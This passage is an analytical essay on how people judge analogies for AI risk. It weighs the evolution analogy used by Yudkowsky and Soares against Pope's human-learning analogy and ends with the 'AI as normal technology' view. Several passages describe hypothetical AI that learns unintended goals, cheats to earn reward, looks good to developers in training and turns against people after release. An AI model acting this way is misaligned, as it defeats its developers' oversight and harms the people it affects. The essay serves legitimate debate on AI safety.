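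An appeal to the stakes is more likely to be honest if the person making it keeps taking them seriously. MacCoun describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which some students tested positive for a fictitious enzyme that was supposedly dangerous. These students were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as students who tested negative. Caution could explain the retesting, but it does not easily explain why they also rated the associated disease as less serious. A skeptic who wants very strong proof of catastrophe because the remedy is so burdensome should be just as careful in estimating how bad the catastrophe would be.

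### When an analogy conflicts with well-supported beliefs

It can be sensible to distrust an analogy because of its conclusion, just as it is sensible to assume that a thermometer is broken if it reads 90°F during a snowstorm.

Suppose someone is 90% sure of a claim and then hears an analogy that bears on it. The analogy is equally likely to be a good guide, which points to the truth 90% of the time, or a useless one, which does so 50% of the time. A good guide has an 82% chance of supporting the claim, because either the claim is true and the guide is right (0.9 × 0.9) or the claim is false and the guide is wrong (0.1 × 0.1). A useless one has a 50% chance. So if the analogy supports the claim, the chance that it is a good guide rises to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50), or about 62%. If it counts against the claim, the chance falls to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%.

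This person now trusts a welcome analogy more than twice as much as an unwelcome one, without having made a mistake. Someone who was only 10% sure of the claim would get the same two numbers reversed. A pessimist and a skeptic can therefore both reason correctly and still come to trust the analogies that favor their own side. They would be more even-handed if they were less sure of themselves. At 60% confidence, the figures are 54% and 46%.

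But the unwelcome analogy still counts as evidence. The usual measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An analogy of this kind supports a true claim 70% of the time (the average of 90% and 50%) and a false claim 30% of the time. So a welcome analogy has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 in favor of the claim, and an unwelcome one has a ratio of 7 to 3 against it. Here is what happens to someone who starts out 90% sure:

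| Analogies heard | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the welcome analogy is a good guide | Chance that the unwelcome analogy is a good guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| The welcome one only | 95% | 62% | 50% |
| The unwelcome one only | 79% | 50% | 26% |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 21% |

The last row assumes that the two analogies are independent. They cancel out exactly, even though someone who has heard both trusts one almost three times as much as the other. This is because the ratio of 7 to 3 already allows for the chance that the analogy is useless.

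It is a tempting mistake to make that allowance twice. Someone who is 90% confident in the claim might hear both analogies, lower their trust in the unwelcome one to 26% because it conflicts with their belief, raise their trust in the other to 62%, and only then work out how much each should move them. The unwelcome analogy now has a ratio of only about 3 to 2 against the claim, while the welcome one has about 3 to 1 in favor, so their confidence rises to about 95% on evidence that was perfectly balanced. An opponent who starts at 10% and makes the same mistake drops to about 5%, and both will feel that they gave the other side a hearing.

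Refuting an unwelcome analogy also doesn't add support for the claim. If the critic proves that the analogy is useless, their confidence returns from 79% to 90%, its level before anyone mentioned the analogy. It can go higher only if the critic learns something further from the failure. For instance, a thorough and fair search for opposing analogies might turn up nothing good, when the critic would have expected to find something if the claim were false.

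This assumes that the critic has grounds for the 90% that don't depend on the favored analogy. A pessimist who believes in an AI catastrophe mainly because of the comparison with evolution can't use that belief to dismiss the comparison with electricity. The belief is only as well supported as the evolution analogy, so the pessimist has to compare the two analogies directly.

### Koehler's test of scientists

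The psychologist Jonathan Koehler tested how scientists handle this kind of conflict in a study published in 1993. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, he sent a description of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and about a third replied. The descriptions varied in how well the experiment was designed, including how it separated the sender from the receiver, and in whether the result was positive or negative. Both groups rated experiments higher when the results agreed with their beliefs. The skeptics seem to have done this more, although the difference was only marginally significant.

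In another experiment, which MacCoun summarizes, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about invented issues and then showed them studies. People rated the studies that agreed with their beliefs higher, and the gap was larger among those with strong beliefs. The numerical example has the same pattern, since someone who is 90% sure treats the two analogies much more unequally than someone who is 60% sure. So the skeptics of telepathy may have rated the studies more unequally simply because they were surer.

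That defense covers only faults that the report doesn't mention. A surprising result can be a sign of such a fault, but it can't make the method the report describes any worse. Two people who read the same description of how the experimenters kept sender and receiver apart should give it the same mark, whatever the result was. Stated similarities and differences in an analogy should be judged the same way. A skeptic may suspect that something is wrong with the comparison to evolution without being able to say what, but shouldn't deny a similarity just because of the conclusion it supports.

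Scientists whose claims face stricter scrutiny find it frustrating. Williams complains in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?* that skeptics almost always insist on different standards for telepathy and similar claims, so nobody knows what standard the evidence has to meet. Williams discusses a possible improvement that others have proposed, which is to state prior beliefs openly as numbers. This would help with AI too. Someone who says "I think this analogy is decent evidence, but I started at 2%" gives an opponent something to argue about, unlike someone who raises a fresh objection to each new analogy.

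*The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), a post on the same blog as *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, points out that parapsychologists produce positive results about as easily as other scientists do. If telepathy isn't real, then a false claim can pass the usual tests, so the post recommends larger samples, more replication and stricter statistics for science in general. Someone who decides that a persuasive analogy for AI is misleading should likewise trust their own persuasive analogies a little less, because they have just learned that a persuasive analogy can mislead.

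### Kelly on searching for flaws in unwelcome evidence

In a well-known experiment, people who disagreed about capital punishment read the same mixed evidence and ended up disagreeing more. Kelly asks whether this has to be irrational. Most people examine evidence against their beliefs more closely, as Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, and the flaws they notice are often real. Their response would be irrational if they instead ignored that evidence, as dogmatists do, reasoning that their belief is true and so any evidence against it must be misleading.

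Kelly illustrates the difference by imagining that Socrates's companion Cebes is sure that humans have no immortal soul, and that Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes decides that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and he doesn't look for the mistake. In the other, he also expects a mistake, but he looks for it and finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Cebes would never have looked so hard if he had liked the conclusion. Kelly thinks this doesn't matter, since the mistake is as good a reason to reject the argument as it would be if a believer in immortality had found it. By the same reasoning, a real flaw that a skeptic finds in a pessimist's analogy counts against the analogy, however much the skeptic wanted to find one.

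Kelly adds that scientists also divide their attention unequally, working hard on observations that an accepted theory can't explain and spending little time inventing new explanations for those it can. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) interprets him as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational.

Kelly is less permissive about what people may believe afterward. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who ran the capital punishment experiment, saw nothing wrong with giving more credence to studies that fit a well-founded belief. Kelly answers that this can make a person's conclusions depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Suppose someone undecided hears the analogy in the numerical example that favors the claim, and moves to 70%. If they then give the opposing analogy less weight because it conflicts with their new opinion, they end up at about 54%.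 If they had heard the same two analogies in the opposite order, they would have ended up at about 46%. Someone who does the calculation correctly returns to 50% in either order.

According to MacCoun, Lord, Ross and Lepper thought their subjects' "sin" was using evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified how they judged it. A person who goes from 90% to 95% confidence after seeing balanced evidence makes this mistake.

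Someone who avoids that mistake can still end up with a lopsided view because they know more of the flaws on one side. Kelly compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who reports everything bad about him and leaves out everything good. It is reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn that the reports are selective, and then you have to adjust. People who know that they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence should likewise be less confident in the beliefs this favors. If a pessimist can name twenty problems with the comparison to electricity and two with the comparison to evolution, that is partly because the pessimist has looked harder for problems with the first.

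### Hahn and Harris on what counts as bias

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, defend unequal treatment more strongly. They argue that a tendency counts as a bias only if it leads people away from the truth on average, across a broad range of cases, and some other available method does better. Most experiments on motivated reasoning show only that people treat agreeable and disagreeable evidence differently, and the experimenters assume that they shouldn't.

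Much of the chapter's case depends on how far we trust the people who report evidence. Most of what we know about scientific tests comes from other people's reports, and a surprising report should lower our trust in whoever made it. People who start with different beliefs may therefore reasonably disagree about how strong the same report is as evidence. According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, even two ideally rational people can end up further apart after learning the same facts, and this can happen even if they keep getting shared evidence forever.

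In the numerical example, an analogy has the same strength for everyone because everyone starts with even odds that it is a good guide. But people's experience of analogies may differ, and someone who has often seen comparisons with wild animals fail might start at 20%. For that person, an unwelcome analogy of this sort would have a ratio of about 7 to 5 instead of 7 to 3. This difference is justified only if the failures were on other subjects, where somebody could check the outcome. If the skeptic counts the comparisons as failures because they suggested that AI is dangerous, the skeptic is again using one belief twice.

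Hahn and Harris concede that reasoning of this kind sometimes protects false beliefs. They describe a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which reasoners receive information from the world and from one another, and adjust their trust in each other according to what they hear. Most of them converge on the truth, but some end up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagrees with them. Hahn and Harris argue that a method can fail occasionally and still be good on average. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, take a similar view of the general habit of fitting new evidence to old beliefs. They think it mostly serves people well but goes wrong when the old beliefs are false or carry too much weight.

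In a dispute about AI, it is not very reassuring that a method works well on average, because nobody can test it on a thousand arrivals of superhuman AI. Olsson's simulated reasoners also keep receiving information directly from the world, which presumably corrects many of them. People can learn a good deal from existing AI systems, but the catastrophe they disagree about either hasn't happened yet or never will. Someone in the position of Olsson's unlucky minority might not find out for a long time, and would feel the same as someone in the majority.

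Evidence also suggests that people go beyond what this defense allows. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) found that people not only doubt good information they dislike but also treat weak information they like, such as an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence. A defender of Hahn and Harris can explain part of this, since a welcome analogy gains some trust in the numerical example too. But whether something counts as evidence at all shouldn't depend on which side it helps. *Of preferences and priors* tried to separate what people believed from what they wanted to be true, and found that each independently distorted their judgments of scientific studies. Of the two, only prior belief can be a good reason for distrust.

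A critic who appeals to well-supported beliefs should therefore be able to say how much an unwelcome analogy has changed their confidence. In the numerical example, someone who starts out confident becomes eleven percentage points less so. The right figure for a real analogy may be much smaller, but a critic who has heard dozens of unwelcome analogies over the years without becoming any less confident is probably ignoring them.

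## Evolution and human learning as analogies for AI training

Pessimists often compare AI training to evolution. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who is much more optimistic, thinks this comparison is nearly worthless and that we would do better to look at how individual people learn. Evolution and human learning both differ from AI training in many ways, so either side could be applying a double standard.

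Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for an organism's success at passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. The pessimists' argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favored whatever raised our ancestors' fitness.
2. Our ancestors didn't come to want fitness itself. They wanted things that usually led to it, such as sex, sweet food and the company of people they loved.
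3. Technology later let people have these things without the fitness, and they invented condoms and ice cream.
4. Developers also produce AI by repeatedly favoring whatever scores well. A powerful AI may therefore want things that merely went along with good scores in training, and may pursue them in ways that nobody intended.

Yudkowsky was making this argument long before modern chatbots existed. His early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the grandmothers that a designer who cared only about fitness would have built. These grandmothers would babysit their grandchildren until they themselves became sick enough to burden the family, and then commit suicide. Real grandmothers don't want this. Part of the explanation is that no one understood natural selection until less than two centuries ago, so our ancestors could hardly have made fitness their goal.

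The argument took its current form in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent*, the analogy is the book's main argument that gradient descent cannot produce a safe AI.

The book's online supplement extends the argument to kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans predicted one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which worked because their brains were alike. The imagined feelings were never fully separate from their own, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't have a humanlike body or start out with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch, and it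 may learn to predict their pain without being bothered by it.

People can use evolution to argue for a modest claim or an ambitious one. The modest claim is that selecting a mind for something doesn't guarantee that it will want that thing. *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, calls evolution "a perfectly fine example" for points like this one, and few people would disagree. The ambitious claim is a forecast that AI will probably end up with goals so different from ours that the result is a catastrophe. Evolution has to resemble AI training much more closely to support this claim than to support the modest one.

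### The sharp left turn

Pessimists also use evolution to predict how fast AI will improve. Human brains have changed little in the last fifty thousand years, but in that time people went from stone tools to spacecraft. Soares expects a similar "sharp left turn" in which AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields at once and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Someone could expect a sudden jump without expecting AI to have unintended goals, or the reverse.

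Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump in capabilities to culture. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, so only their genes carry improvements forward. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned. Pope supposes that a brain updates twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning outlives the learner, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Human brains already learned quickly, so once people could pass on some of the results, the jump didn't require a sudden large improvement in the brain's ability to learn.

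AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run, which *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025), summarizing Pope, compares to a single continuous lifetime. Pope doubts that OpenAI's tuning of GPT-4's design used as much computing power in total as the final run. He also mentions a training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on an inner learning process as on the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing nearly all the inner learning.

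Pope says that an AI would make a jump for the same reason humans did only if its developer built an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, gave it about a billion times the resources of the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it use landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its safety record.

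This is a good reason to stop citing evolution as evidence for a jump, but it isn't evidence against one. Pope describes two other ways progress could speed up sharply. AI could take over more of the research that improves AI, or it could gather its own training data. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than the human one, and an easier one to prepare for, because developers can already experiment with both.

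Pope also expects most safety methods to keep working as AI capabilities advance. He lists eight methods alongside eleven recent capability advances and predicts that no pair will conflict catastrophically. For example, a technique for training a model on human feedback should still work after developers find a more efficient way to use their computing power. He makes an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Pope says it is very important to test this prediction.

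Since Pope wrote the post, developers have begun rewarding models for solving hard problems through chains of thought, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. A later commenter asked whether this comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions after all. Another replied that it doesn't, because gradient descent can learn from the content of the reasoning, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal experiences. A model also keeps what it knows about human values from one problem to the next, while each animal starts over. But the same commenter expects developers to move away from reasoning in human language, which might remove the first difference. Charlie Steiner similarly wrote in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* that evolution might be a better analogy than human learning for future systems if they do a lot of learning about how to learn.

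### Pope's objections to the lesson about goals

Pope mainly objects that evolution and gradient descent change different things. Evolution changes a genome, which builds a brain, including the reward circuitry that makes sugar pleasant and injuries painful. The brain then learns what to value over a lifetime. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking. Pope argues that once you know a person's reward circuitry, way of learning and upbringing, you can't predict their values any better by also knowing about evolution.

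Evolution also acts on far less information than gradient descent does. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts all of a model's billions or trillions of numbers with each batch of text.

Pope's next objection concerns the condom example. He says that ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs, because each person's brain starts fresh and learns from its own surroundings. Pessimists treat them as a single run, as if evolution had trained humans on the savannah and then released them into the modern world, where they began to misbehave. Since people today grew up in the modern world, it is unsurprising that they behave differently from their ancestors, and this tells us little about how a finished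 AI will behave when it meets something new.

A pessimist could reply that evolution trained the genome, and that the genome did move from the savannah to the city. This is true, but a genome is more like a network's design and reward rules than a mind with goals. On this reading, the lesson of evolution is that a design that gives good results in one training environment may give bad results in another. Developers should take that risk seriously, but it differs from the risk that an AI will behave well in training and turn against people after its release.

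Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness. Natural selection can only act on traits that vary, and no early human had the concept of fitness, so none could value it more than the others did. By contrast, human values appear constantly in a modern AI's training data. In his longer reply to Yudkowsky, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he similarly argues that evolution couldn't select against wanting ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalize an AI for behavior they don't want.

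Both sides accept the fact about early humans, which is also part of Yudkowsky's explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter*, but they disagree about what follows from it. I.Q. tests in a language the children don't speak would provide little evidence about the children, and likewise a failure that evolution couldn't have avoided provides little evidence about developers who might succeed. But an AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily share them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

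### Why Pope prefers human learning

Pope prefers to compare AI training to within-lifetime learning, the learning a brain does between birth and death. Like gradient descent, it changes the thinking system itself, which has a huge number of adjustable parts. Pope also argues that it gives us more evidence than evolution does. Humanity evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains and in very different surroundings. We can also watch people learn and run experiments on them, while we know little about which pressures shaped our ancestors' minds.

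He once estimated that about 60% of our evidence on how training shapes goals should come from human learning, 4% from evolution, and the remaining 36% from everything else, including economics, politics and experiments on AI. He has since shifted much of the weight toward the experiments.

Human learning suggests to Pope that a mind's values depend a lot on what it found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and wouldn't get rid of dogs after becoming very powerful. However, people don't only pursue reward. Pope imagines a button that would flood a person's brain with reward but kill a member of their family. Most people wouldn't press it, because they care about their family and not only about the feeling.

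He counts this as a kind of misalignment, since the brain's reward system trained these people and they now refuse to maximize reward. So Pope's source supports the pessimists' modest claim, but it gives less support to the ambitious one, because people's values are still recognizably connected to what shaped them.

### The same differences applied to both sources

Human learning has plenty of disanalogies of its own, and Pope's case depends on whether he treats them as he treats evolution's.

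| Possible difference from AI training | Evolution | Human learning | Pope's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes a genome that builds the learner, and not the learner itself | Yes | No | This is his main reason for preferring human learning |
| It relies on inborn reward circuitry that AI lacks | Yes | Yes | He compares the circuitry to an AI's reward function |
| It involves a living body | Yes | Yes | He doesn't discuss it |
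| It continues without a separate period of use | Yes | Yes | He uses this against the evolution analogy |
| It doesn't begin with a vast amount of human text | Yes | Yes, though children hear people talk | He thinks AI's exposure to human values is good news |
| It offers few independent trials | Yes, if only humanlike intelligence counts | In part, since all the learners are human | He counts billions of people |
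| No designer can inspect the mind and retrain it | Yes | Mostly, since parents can correct a child but not start over | He thinks developers' control is good news |

Pope's argument is weakest on continual learning. He says that evolution isn't an example of training followed by release because people keep learning all their lives. But this also makes human learning unlike most AI, which does nearly all of its learning before release. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman takes this difference as one of several signs that human learning is a worse comparison than evolution. Another is that developers train AI on the whole internet's worth of text, far more than any child reads.

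Pope has a partial answer. A person who emigrates takes the same brain and values to the new country, though both may change there, whereas the hunter-gatherer and the office worker had different brains. Emigration is still not much like releasing an AI that has stopped learning, but it is closer than the story about condoms.

The number of trials depends on the question. Billions of people count as billions of trials if we ask how upbringing affects values, but as close to one trial if we ask what a mind with a very different reward system would want, because nearly all people have the same basic circuitry. Pope admits that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds and that this "greatly limits" what we can conclude from them, but he replies that human evolution is an even smaller sample. Pessimists have a similar problem counting evolution's trials. Evolution has produced humanlike intelligence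 once but social animals many times, and Yudkowsky and Soares use these other species as evidence when they mention that lions kill one another's cubs.

Reward circuitry is probably the most important remaining difference. Children who grow up with dogs often love them, but presumably this is partly because the human brain makes affection and company rewarding. Developers might instead reward an AI for working code and satisfied customers. Pope's general idea that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it may well apply to AI, but an AI may not receive the particular rewards that make most people reasonably kind. Human learning is therefore better evidence that an AI's values will reflect its training than that they will resemble ours.

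### What human learning predicts about addiction and power

Pope doesn't claim that human learning makes alignment look easy, and two familiar facts about people suggest that it isn't.

Drugs such as heroin act on the brain's reward circuitry. Most people turn them down, as Pope's example of the button would lead us to expect. But some people who take them repeatedly come to want the drug more than the job or the children they used to care about. So people's values seem to hold up better when they are offered a new source of reward than when they have been using it for months. This matters for any AI that keeps learning, especially if it has found a way to earn rewards by cheating. Pope accepts that many people would "screw themselves over" if they could recklessly modify themselves.

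His example about power is reassuring partly because it concerns a dog lover's treatment of dogs. A dog lover with enormous power would surely spare the dogs, but might go on eating chicken every day. People who worry about a powerful AI worry mostly about what it will do to those it doesn't care about. Human history offers plenty of evidence on this, much of it grim. Stalin, who had a human brain and a human childhood, was responsible for the deaths of millions of people.

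Ruthless people are more likely to seek power and keep it, so we can't use dictators to estimate how often an ordinary person would become a tyrant. But dictators do show that a mind can learn from human rewards and human company and still do catastrophic harm when nobody can stop it. Pope says the outcome would depend on which person you chose, and a skeptic who uses human learning as a forecast has to include the bad choices.

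### Whether pessimists accept only evolution's bad news

Evolution also produced kind and honest people, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't expect training to make AIs kind and honest. Looking friendly helped our ancestors, and because the genome is small, the simplest way to make people look friendly was to make them actually friendly. Gradient descent can store far more in an AI, including a vast number of patterns for seeming friendly in different situations, so making the AI care about anyone is less necessary.

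Pope cites the same difference. He says we can't infer AI's failures from evolution because evolution worked through a genome, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the same reason for why we can't infer AI's kindness from it. They seem to accept evolution as evidence for bad outcomes but not for good ones.

The double standard has a reasonable defense. If you change half the ingredients in a cake recipe, you can be fairly sure you won't get the same cake. Likewise, kindness is a specific result that may need specific causes, while "something other than what the developers wanted" covers nearly everything else. A difference between evolution and gradient descent can therefore weaken a prediction that AI will be kind much more than a prediction that it won't be what its developers wanted.

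The defense supports the claim that AI will turn out differently from humans, but a different outcome isn't necessarily a bad one. To predict a catastrophe, pessimists also need to show that only a narrow range of goals would be acceptable. A neural network's greater capacity might even help developers, since it lets them specify what they want in far more detail than a genome allows. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to argue against expecting AI to be kind, but they don't consider whether it might also help training avoid evolution's failure.

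*Human Values Are Contingent* rejects the idea that we can "raise the AI like a child", because culture's effect on people depends on the details of the human brain. A few lines later, it notes that people's values differ a great deal and calls this a bad sign for anyone who wants to build minds reliably. If AI is too unlike us for good human upbringings to be reassuring, it is hard to see why human disagreements should be alarming. Some causes of those disagreements are also missing from AI. No two people have quite the same genes and childhood, but a company can make a million identical copies of one trained model.

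Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the variety of human values. They say only that it doesn't make the problem look easy, whereas someone who wants to raise an AI like a child relies on the comparison to keep everyone safe. That is a reason to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for less evidence, but they should still have mentioned the difference.

### Cannell's claim that evolution solved alignment

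Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, draws the opposite lesson from evolution to the one pessimists draw. He measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He also says that if intelligence usually caused a species to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but none are known.

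Katja Grace similarly suggests in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection", which in its broadest sense favors whatever tends to exist.

A commenter objected that Cannell had misunderstood natural selection, which favors genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number of copies. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbors will spread even if it also makes the whole species slightly less fertile and eventually drives it to extinction. People who choose to have few children reduce their genes' share, and many of them know it, so by this measure evolution has not made them want what it selected for.

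Cannell replied that his argument doesn't depend on such details, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. He also argued that selection works on groups and species. The commenter answered that this kind of selection is much weaker, and accused him of taking an extreme outcome and declaring afterward that it had been the goal.

The commenter seems to be right about how genes spread. It would be fair to ask the pessimists the same question, since evolution has no goals and "fitness" is also a description that people supply. But they can justify their choice independently, because a gene's share predicts whether it will spread and the total number of copies doesn't. Rejecting Cannell's measure is therefore not a double standard.

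The argument from the missing ruins is separate, and the correction about gene shares doesn't refute it. It is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that became this intelligent, and as Cannell admits, we couldn't be here to discuss it if ours had died out. A pessimist can fairly dismiss it for these reasons, but then can't treat the human failure to want fitness as strong evidence, because that comes from the same single case.

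### Attempts to do without evolution

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who worries about AI risk, also dislikes the evolution analogy. In his 2021 post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which Pope builds on, he argued that people will mostly design AI's learning algorithm themselves. They may use an automated search to choose some settings, but he thinks that wouldn't make the process much like evolution, because they would still understand what they built.

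Byrnes has nevertheless rebuilt the pessimists' argument using human learning. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans a hundred thousand years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and adds rewards, each for a sensible reason. They feel pain so that they will avoid injury, and they enjoy sugar because it is good for them on the savannah. She tests her design there, fixes some problems and then leaves people to themselves.

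When Ev looks again, people are drinking cola and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to suppress it. In Byrnes's analogy, Ev stands for the programmers, a human lifetime for an AI's training, and adults for the finished AIs. He concludes that even careful designers will be surprised by what an AI cares about once it can invent new technology and act on its own.

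This version avoids Pope's main objection because Byrnes compares AI training to a lifetime of learning rather than to the selection of genes. Some of the other differences remain. Ev doesn't train anyone on human writing, and she never comes back to correct a mistake. Byrnes thinks people will eventually leave some AIs to act without detailed approval, so he treats her long absence as part of the forecast. A skeptic who expects developers to keep watching and retraining their systems will find the story much less worrying. That skeptic and Byrnes would be disagreeing about what developers will do, which is more useful to argue about than the condom example.

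Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the dispute through two characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir calls evolution "our only example" of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Simplicia answers that developers train AI for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. In one case, researchers looked inside a network trained on a type of arithmetic and found that it had learned a correct method.

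Simplicia thinks evolution gave such strange results because it provided so little guidance. Its only feedback was which genes spread, while developers can supply billions of examples of what they want. She also questions how Doomimir describes evolution's goal. When farmers breed cows for milk, we say they selected for milk, not "fitness". By the same standard, evolution selected people to mate, hunt, make friends and avoid disease, and people do want most of these things.

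Doomimir has counterexamples from breeding. When farmers bred the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbors lay fewer. Simplicia agrees that a careless breeder will get surprises, but thinks a careful one can predict many of them. She even thinks aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that we would come to care about sex, sugar and fun.

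By the end of the dialogue, Doomimir and Simplicia's disagreement depends less on evolution. Neither thinks that training automatically produces the goal a developer intended. Doomimir believes that a good future requires hitting a tiny target, perhaps as unlikely as guessing 100 coin flips in a row. Simplicia suspects that an approximation of human values would preserve much of what matters. Pessimists also need to settle this question before they can conclude that an AI with different goals would be catastrophic, and the history of human evolution can't settle it.

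Some people would drop both analogies and rely on experiments. Twenty years ago, when nobody had a capable AI to study, a broad comparison with evolution may have been among the best evidence available. Now researchers can train a model in a particular way and see what it does in situations that weren't in its training. Even crude experiments are more direct evidence about AI than a comparison with human evolution. It may also be that nothing familiar resembles AI closely enough, in which case an analogy only makes people feel that they understand it.

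This is good advice, and Pope's own shift toward experimental results is a step in the same direction. But experiments still require judgments about similarity, because researchers test today's models to learn about more powerful ones. Today's models become the source of the analogy, and future AI becomes the target. Doomimir says that a model's good behavior proves little because developers selected it for looking good to them. A skeptic could reply that bad behavior in an artificial test also proves little. Each of them should say whether the opposite experimental result would have changed their mind.

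### Verdicts on Pope and the pessimists

Pope judges both analogies himself and uses both to predict how training shapes goals, so the first two conditions for a double standard hold. The third mostly fails, because his main objection to evolution, that it changes a genome and not a mind, doesn't apply to human learning. His point about continual learning counts against both sources, though less against human learning. He also admits in a footnote to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human learning isn't even "that informative" and only has to beat evolution, which he considers a very low bar. The charge against him fails because human learning shares more of the relevant causes with AI training than evolution does.

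He does go too far when he says that if the mechanism behind the human jump is absent from AI development, we shouldn't mention evolution, even as an illustration, when we forecast how fast AI will progress. A similar rule for goals would forbid his example of the dog lover until someone showed that an AI's rewards work enough like a child's.

The case against Yudkowsky and Soares is stronger. They consider both evolution's failure to make people want fitness and its success in making them kind, but they reject only the hopeful inference on the ground that evolution worked through a genome. Both inferences are forecasts, and the genome is a problem for both. This isn't a clear double standard, because of the fifth condition: predicting kindness requires a closer match than predicting that something will go differently from the plan. That difference doesn't justify predicting catastrophe unless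 they have separate grounds for thinking that nearly all the alternatives are deadly. Their remark about the variety of human values comes closest to a double standard, but it avoids being one mainly because they use it to support so little.

Other pessimists may be more or less consistent in how they judge analogies. Byrnes is a counterexample even to Barnett's milder complaint that pessimists choose evolution over human learning. He gave up the evolution analogy, adopted the human learning analogy that skeptics prefer, and remained worried.

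## Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and electricity as analogies for AI

Comparisons with evolution are about what an AI might come to want, but governments also have to decide what kind of technology AI is. If it resembles electricity, ordinary laws and gradual adjustment may be enough. If it resembles nuclear weapons, governments may need treaties, inspections and limits on who can build it. Critics reject each comparison by pointing to ways AI is different, but several of those differences also count against the other comparison.

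### AI as normal technology

The best-known defense of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

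Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the steps between a laboratory result and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organizations slowly rearrange their work to take advantage of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step can happen only so fast, so AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They also think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so society will have many chances to intervene after a new capability appears.

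They therefore want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favor early warning systems, incident reports and better defenses against cyberattacks. They oppose nonproliferation, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI, arguing that the necessary knowledge has already spread too widely and that limits would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses.

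Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later told readers of AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter named after their essay, not to think of them as AI skeptics. They expect AI to have profound effects and accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing. But they are skeptical about AI risk, because they regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as too speculative to justify drastic measures.

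They use electricity to forecast how AI will spread, as well as to illustrate their view. They acknowledge "obvious differences" between AI and past technologies, but consider the two similar enough to expect AI to spread in the same way unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. It is therefore fair to ask whether the differences undermine the forecast.

### Why nuclear power and not nuclear weapons

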